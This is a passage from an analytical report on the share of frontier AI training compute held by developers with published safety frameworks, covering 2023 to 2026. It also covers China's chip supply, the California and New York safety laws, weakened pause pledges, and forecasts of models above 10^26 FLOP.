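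The main limit for now is the supply of high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips will use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 will use slower memory that suits only some work, and the rest depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign parts. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign memory stacks before US controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei could make about 1 million H100e a year by 2028, or roughly 1% of Nvidia's output.

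Some Chinese developers have begun training on Huawei's chips. Zhipu trained a version of GLM-5.2 on them, according to Graylin and colleagues. Huawei's Atlas 950 system, due in late 2026, will connect up to 8,192 chips to make up for each chip's limited power, though Triolo expects its first users to be Huawei itself and state-backed companies. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). At a third of peak speed, a training run there could reach 10^26 FLOP in about six weeks, if the software could support a run of that size.

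### Where 2026 leaves the comparison

Demand for compute in China is likely to grow faster than the domestic chip supply. Corvino projected that China would need about 5 million H100e by the end of 2026 if inference demand only doubled that year, and about 11 million if it grew fivefold. Huawei's output and smuggling at Epoch AI's estimated 2025 rate of 480,000 would together add about 1.4 million, bringing Zakaria's total to 4.2 million. Other Chinese chipmakers would add some more. Companies that still needed compute would have to buy H200s or rent abroad.

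Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts yearly growth in world computing capacity at 2.6-fold. If the five laboratories only matched that rate, they would have about 16 million H100e by the end of 2026, or 79% of the combined pool. If Chinese rentals also grew 2.6-fold, the laboratories' share would be 73%. These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, but they suggest that the share now depends more on how many chips Chinese companies can rent than on how many Huawei can make.

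## How the share moved from 2023 to 2026

Developers with published safety frameworks account for about 90% of the compute in the large training runs of 2023, 60% in 2024 and 99% in the first half of 2025. The share for developers that signed safety commitments fell less, from 100% to 89%, and then rose to 99%. Both sets of figures use each developer's status in late 2025, even for models released before the developer had made any commitment. If only frameworks in force on a model's release date count, the share rises from 0% in 2023 to 28% in 2024 and 43% in the first half of 2025.

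No comparable figure exists for 2026, because developers have released too little information about their newest models. The commitments also changed in ways that neither share measures. States began to require safety frameworks by law, and leading developers weakened their pledges to pause.

### The yearly series

The series covers the 25 models on Epoch AI's list that have compute estimates, dating each model by its first public announcement. The table gives the estimates in units of 10^25 FLOP.

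| Period | Models from developers with a framework | Models from developers without one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 2.1; GPT-4 Turbo 2.2; Gemini 1.0 Ultra 5.0 | Inflection-2 1.0 | 10.3 |
| 2024 | Claude 3 Opus 1.6; Gemini 1.5 Pro 1.6; GPT-4o 3.8; Nemotron-4 1.8; Claude 3.5 Sonnet 3.6; Llama 3.1 3.8; Grok-2 3.0 | GLM-4 1.2; Mistral Large 1.1; Metabrain 1.1; Inflection-2.5 1.0; Mistral Large 2 2.1; GLM-4-Plus 3.6; Doubao-pro 2.5 | 31.8 |
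| January to June 2025 | Grok-3 46.0; Claude 3.7 Sonnet 3.4; GPT-4.5 6.4; Llama 4 Behemoth 5.2; Claude Sonnet 4 5.0; Claude Opus 4 15.0 | Pangu Ultra 1.1 | 82.1 |

For 2024, the models in the third column total 12.6 units, so the published share is (31.8 − 12.6) ÷ 31.8, or 60%. Only ByteDance's Doubao-pro and Aramco's Metabrain came from developers that did not sign at Seoul. Together they used 3.6 units, so the signed share is 89%.

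The dates of two models are debatable. Google announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra in December 2023 but did not offer it to the public until February 2024. Counting it in 2024 changes the published share to 81% for 2023 and 66% for 2024. Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025 while still training it, but excluding it leaves the 2025 share at 99%.

The share dipped in 2024 because several mid-sized developers without a framework released models above 10^25 FLOP. In 2023, only OpenAI, Google and Inflection had passed that threshold. Eleven developers released models above it in 2024, and the five without a framework (Zhipu, Mistral, Inflection, ByteDance and Aramco) made seven of the year's 14 models. The largest training run used less than four times as much compute as the smallest, so no single developer dominated the total.

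In early 2025 the leading developers widened their lead in compute. Grok-3 alone took more compute than all 14 of the 2024 models together. Without Grok-3, the published share would still be 97%, because Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.5 were also far larger than Huawei's Pangu Ultra, the only run in that half-year by a developer without a framework.

Part of the recovery may come from missing data. Mistral released Medium 3 in May 2025, and Epoch AI has no compute estimate for it. If training it took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice as much as Mistral Large 2, the published share for the half-year would be 93%, still far above the 2024 figure.

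### Counting only promises already in force

Scoring each model by what its developer had promised when the model was released depends on the date of each developer's safety framework. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy dates from September 2023, according to METR's *Published company policies*. OpenAI followed in December 2023, Google DeepMind in May 2024, Meta in February 2025 and Nvidia in early 2025. xAI published its final version in August 2025. The Seoul Commitments date from 21 May 2024, and Nvidia signed them in February 2025.

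| Period | Signed, by late-2025 status | Signed at release | Published, by late-2025 status | Published at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| 2024 | 89% | 51% | 60% | 28% |
| January to June 2025 | 99% | 99% | 99% | 43% |
| All 25 models | 96% | 78% | 88% | 35% |

The zeros for 2023 slightly understate the commitments developers had made. OpenAI, Google and Inflection made voluntary commitments to the White House in July of that year, and released GPT-4 Turbo, Inflection-2 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra afterwards. Those three models account for 80% of the year's compute. The commitments included security testing before release, but none of the three companies had yet named a level of danger at which it would hold a model back.

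In 2024, only Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out under a published framework. Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro three months before publishing its framework, and Meta released Llama 3.1 more than six months before publishing its own. OpenAI released GPT-4o eight days before the Seoul announcement, and counting it as signed would raise the 2024 signed share from 51% to 63%.

The 43% share for early 2025 depends on two judgements. It excludes Grok-3, because xAI's draft framework did not apply to models already in development. Counting the draft would raise the share to 99%. The 43% also includes Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which supply 20 of the 35 covered units. Epoch AI called the compute estimates for both models speculative, and its later index data has no figure for either. Leaving out both models would lower the share to 24%.

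The late-2025 columns are misleading as a history because they count OpenAI as covered in March 2023 by a document it wrote nine months later. Measured by release date, the published share grew each year but was still below half in mid-2025. The two methods agree for models that the six framework developers on the list released after August 2025, when xAI's final version took effect.

### Only runs above 10^26 FLOP

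Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, the one California uses, removes the dip. No model announced in 2023 or 2024 has an estimate that high, so neither share can be calculated for those years. Three models announced in 2025 reach the threshold: Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26), Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26) and Grok 4 (about 5 × 10^26). xAI and Anthropic have both signed and published, so both shares are 100% for 2025.

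By release date the published share is only 14%. xAI released Grok-3 and Grok 4 before its final framework, so only Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 counts, with 15 of the 111 units. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4 probably took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP. If the true figure is near the bottom of that range, xAI made every known run above the line, and the share is zero.

A yearly series with three entries from two companies has little statistical value, but it shows that the published share above 10^26 FLOP has so far depended on the timing of one company's paperwork.

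### Late 2025 and 2026

Public compute estimates for closed models become scarce after early 2025. In Epoch AI's index data, only three models released in the second half of that year have an estimate of 10^25 FLOP or more: Grok 4 at 50 units, GPT-5 at 6.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max at 1.5. Both shares for the half-year are 56.6 ÷ 58.1, or 97%. Measured at each model's release date, the published share is 11%, because Grok 4 came out six weeks before xAI's final framework. It would be 97% if xAI's February draft covered Grok 4, which depends on whether xAI had begun developing the model by then.

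These numbers are very uncertain. Epoch AI labels all three estimates speculative, meaning accurate within a factor of 30 in either direction, so GPT-5 could have taken anywhere from about 2 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^27 FLOP. The data also lacks figures for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Including them would raise the share, because all three come from developers with frameworks.

Training compute has become hardest to measure for the developers that account for most of the published share. According to Stanford HAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose dataset sizes or training times for several of their most compute-intensive models.

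For 2026 the evidence supports only a rough lower bound. Suppose developers with frameworks used no more training compute in 2026 than Grok 4 did, which Epoch AI still lists as the largest known run. Developers without frameworks would then need 5 × 10^26 FLOP to bring the published share down to half. That is about 14 runs the size of GLM-4-Plus, their largest estimated run. The published share is therefore very likely above half in 2026. It is much less certain to be above 90%, because in this scenario two runs the size of GLM-4-Plus would bring it below that.

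### A cross-check from countries

Every developer on the list with a framework is American, and Inflection is the only American developer on the list without one, so the American share of training compute differs from the published share only by Inflection's compute. American developers account for 100% of the compute in 2023, 64% in 2024 and 99% in the first half of 2025. In 2024, Chinese developers account for 23%, and Mistral and Aramco for the remaining 14%.

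Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* charts the same split for a broader set of models. It adds up the estimated training compute of the models in Epoch AI's notable models database by year of publication, then divides each total among the United States, China and everyone else. In the August 2026 update, the United States and China account for nearly all of the compute. This fits the 2025 rows above, which include no developer from any other country.

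His chart uses the same institute's estimates and leaves out models that have no estimate, so it is not independent evidence. It also divides a multinational model's compute equally among its countries. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as both American and British, so half of each Gemini model's compute would count as British. The effect is small only because recent Gemini models have no estimates.

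Hardware data provide a more independent comparison, but they fit the large-run figures less well. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* put China at about 15% of the computing performance in its dataset in March 2025, yet Chinese developers account for just over 1% of the large-run compute in that half-year. Chinese companies may spread their chips over many smaller runs, or the list of large runs may miss some of theirs. Stanford HAI also warns that nobody can fully substantiate comparisons of recent American and Chinese training compute, because the American developers have not reported theirs.

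The share is much lower when measured by number of models instead of compute. Stanford HAI counts 95 notable models of all sizes in 2025, including 19 from OpenAI, 12 from Google and 11 from Alibaba. The six framework developers on the list of large runs made about half of the 95, although they account for nearly all of the year's known compute above 10^25 FLOP.

### When the law requires a framework

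Until late 2025, publishing a safety framework was mostly voluntary. California then made it mandatory for some developers with Senate Bill 53, which was signed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. The law applies in full to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must publish a framework, follow it and review it every year, and the state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. Unlike Epoch AI's list, the law counts compute from later fine-tuning towards the FLOP threshold.

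New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to bring it closer to California's law. One difference is that developers must report a serious safety incident to New York within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for incidents that pose no immediate danger.

The laws do not affect the yearly series up to 2025, because all six framework developers had published before Newsom signed the bill. xAI was the last to publish, nearly six weeks before the signing. From 2026, a new framework from a large American company is weak evidence of the company's willingness to restrain itself. xAI, for example, wrote its December 2025 version to comply with the Californian law.

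Legal force also strengthens a framework. Under the Seoul text, a company that ignored its own framework faced embarrassment at worst. In California, the attorney general can now take such a company to court. But the law lets a company choose its own thresholds and does not require it to promise to stop at any of them. A company could comply with a document much weaker than the one it published voluntarily in 2024.

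The published share above 10^26 FLOP will therefore tend towards 100% among large American companies, whatever they think about safety. Developers with too little revenue for the law to cover them, and foreign developers beyond California's practical reach, could keep it lower. No Chinese developer has yet tested that reach, since GLM-4-Plus took only about a third of the law's compute threshold. It is also hard to verify which companies the law covers, because that depends on a compute figure that most large developers no longer publish.

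The signed share has the opposite weakness. Signing the Seoul Commitments is still voluntary, but the list of signatories has not grown since February 2025, so it omits any laboratory founded or funded after that.

### Weakened pledges to pause

METR's index lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy: 1.0 in September 2023, 2.0 in October 2024, 3.0 in February 2026 and six smaller revisions, the latest of which is 3.4. Anthropic counts as having a published policy under every version.

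The most important change was in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, released in 2026. The original policy committed Anthropic to pause training more capable models if its safety measures had not kept up. Version 3.0 made a pause depend partly on competition, so Anthropic no longer promises to stop if it lacks a significant lead over its rivals. OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025, when it reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones.

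The companies have a reasonable argument for this. A developer that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead, with no reduction in risk to the public. But every developer can say the same of the others. A promise that lapses when a competitor moves ahead gives the least protection in a close race, when developers are most tempted to skimp on safety.

The Future of Life Institute lists four companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, as having weakened or voided such pledges. Together they account for 58.7 of the 124.2 units on the list of known runs, or 47%. They are also the only developers on the list of known runs that METR credited with both capability thresholds and conditions for halting development in its December 2025 comparison.

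The other two developers on the list with frameworks are Nvidia and xAI. Nvidia's framework contains no capability thresholds. xAI strengthened its commitment in June 2026, when it pledged to develop or release a model only after judging the risks acceptable. Depending on whether that counts as a firm condition for halting, either 39% or none of the known compute belongs to a developer whose halting pledge has not weakened. The published share is 88% in either case.

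### Forecasts of many more large models

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and more than 200 by 2030. This growth could lower the published share if most of these models come from newcomers.

To make the projection, Epoch AI first estimates the largest training run of each future year from the run's length, performance per dollar, and spending on the training cluster, which has grown about threefold a year. It then assumes that other models will trail the largest roughly as they did from 2010 to 2024, when a few were near the top and many were far below. Finally, it projects the number of notable models per year, which has grown by 18% a year, and counts how many will exceed the threshold.

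| Scenario | Main assumption | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | Spending levels off, with about 3 models a year near the largest run | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | Past trends continue | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | Spending booms and spreads over more than 50 models near the largest run | About 80 | 528 |

A lower threshold brings in more newcomers. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, compared with the 33 on Epoch AI's list in mid-2025.

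What this does to the published share depends on who makes the models and how large they are. If *n* is the fraction of models from developers with frameworks, and their runs are on average *r* times as large as everyone else's:

published share = *n* × *r* ÷ (*n* × *r* + 1 − *n*)

For the 25 known runs with estimates, *n* is 64% and *r* is about 4.2, so the formula reproduces the 88%. The table applies it to other values.

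| Models from developers with frameworks | Runs of equal size | Their runs 4 times larger | Their runs 10 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 50% | 80% | 91% |
| One in five | 20% | 50% | 71% |
| One in ten | 10% | 31% | 53% |

If each of the six framework developers on the list makes two new runs above 10^26 FLOP each year from 2025 through 2029, they will account for 60 of the 235 models in the median scenario. If nobody else writes a framework and the size ratio stays at 4.2, the published share in 2030 would be 59%. The share would stay much higher if the leaders' runs kept growing faster than everyone else's, as they did in early 2025.

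The assumption that newcomers will have no framework is too pessimistic for rich companies, which the Californian law covers, but more realistic for smaller laboratories. At the rental prices used earlier, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $170 million to $250 million. Epoch AI expects the computation bought by each dollar of hardware to grow about 1.3-fold a year, which would cut the cost to roughly $45 million to $70 million by 2030. A start-up with a few hundred million dollars from investors and little revenue could then afford such a run. Under the Californian law, it would have to publish a transparency report when it deployed the model, but not a framework.

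So far, only three models (Grok-3, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4) have public estimates above 10^26 FLOP, far fewer than the median projection of 10 by 2026. With three months of 2026 left, the known total is also well below the total of about 10 projected in the conservative scenario for the start of 2027.

Training runs may really have grown more slowly. GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI describes it as part of a broader trend in which the training compute of the best models grew less than observers had expected a year earlier. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that companies put much of their compute into experiments with training methods before committing to another very large run. Grok 4 may have encouraged that caution, since xAI trained it on more data than any earlier model but testers did not find it much better than smaller rivals.

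Secrecy could explain the shortfall just as well. The forecast covers only models whose compute outsiders can estimate, which excludes most closed models since mid-2025. If developers with frameworks trained most of the missing models, their true share is higher than the known runs suggest. Before GPT-6 came out, Epoch AI predicted that OpenAI would probably train it on more compute than it used for GPT-4.5.
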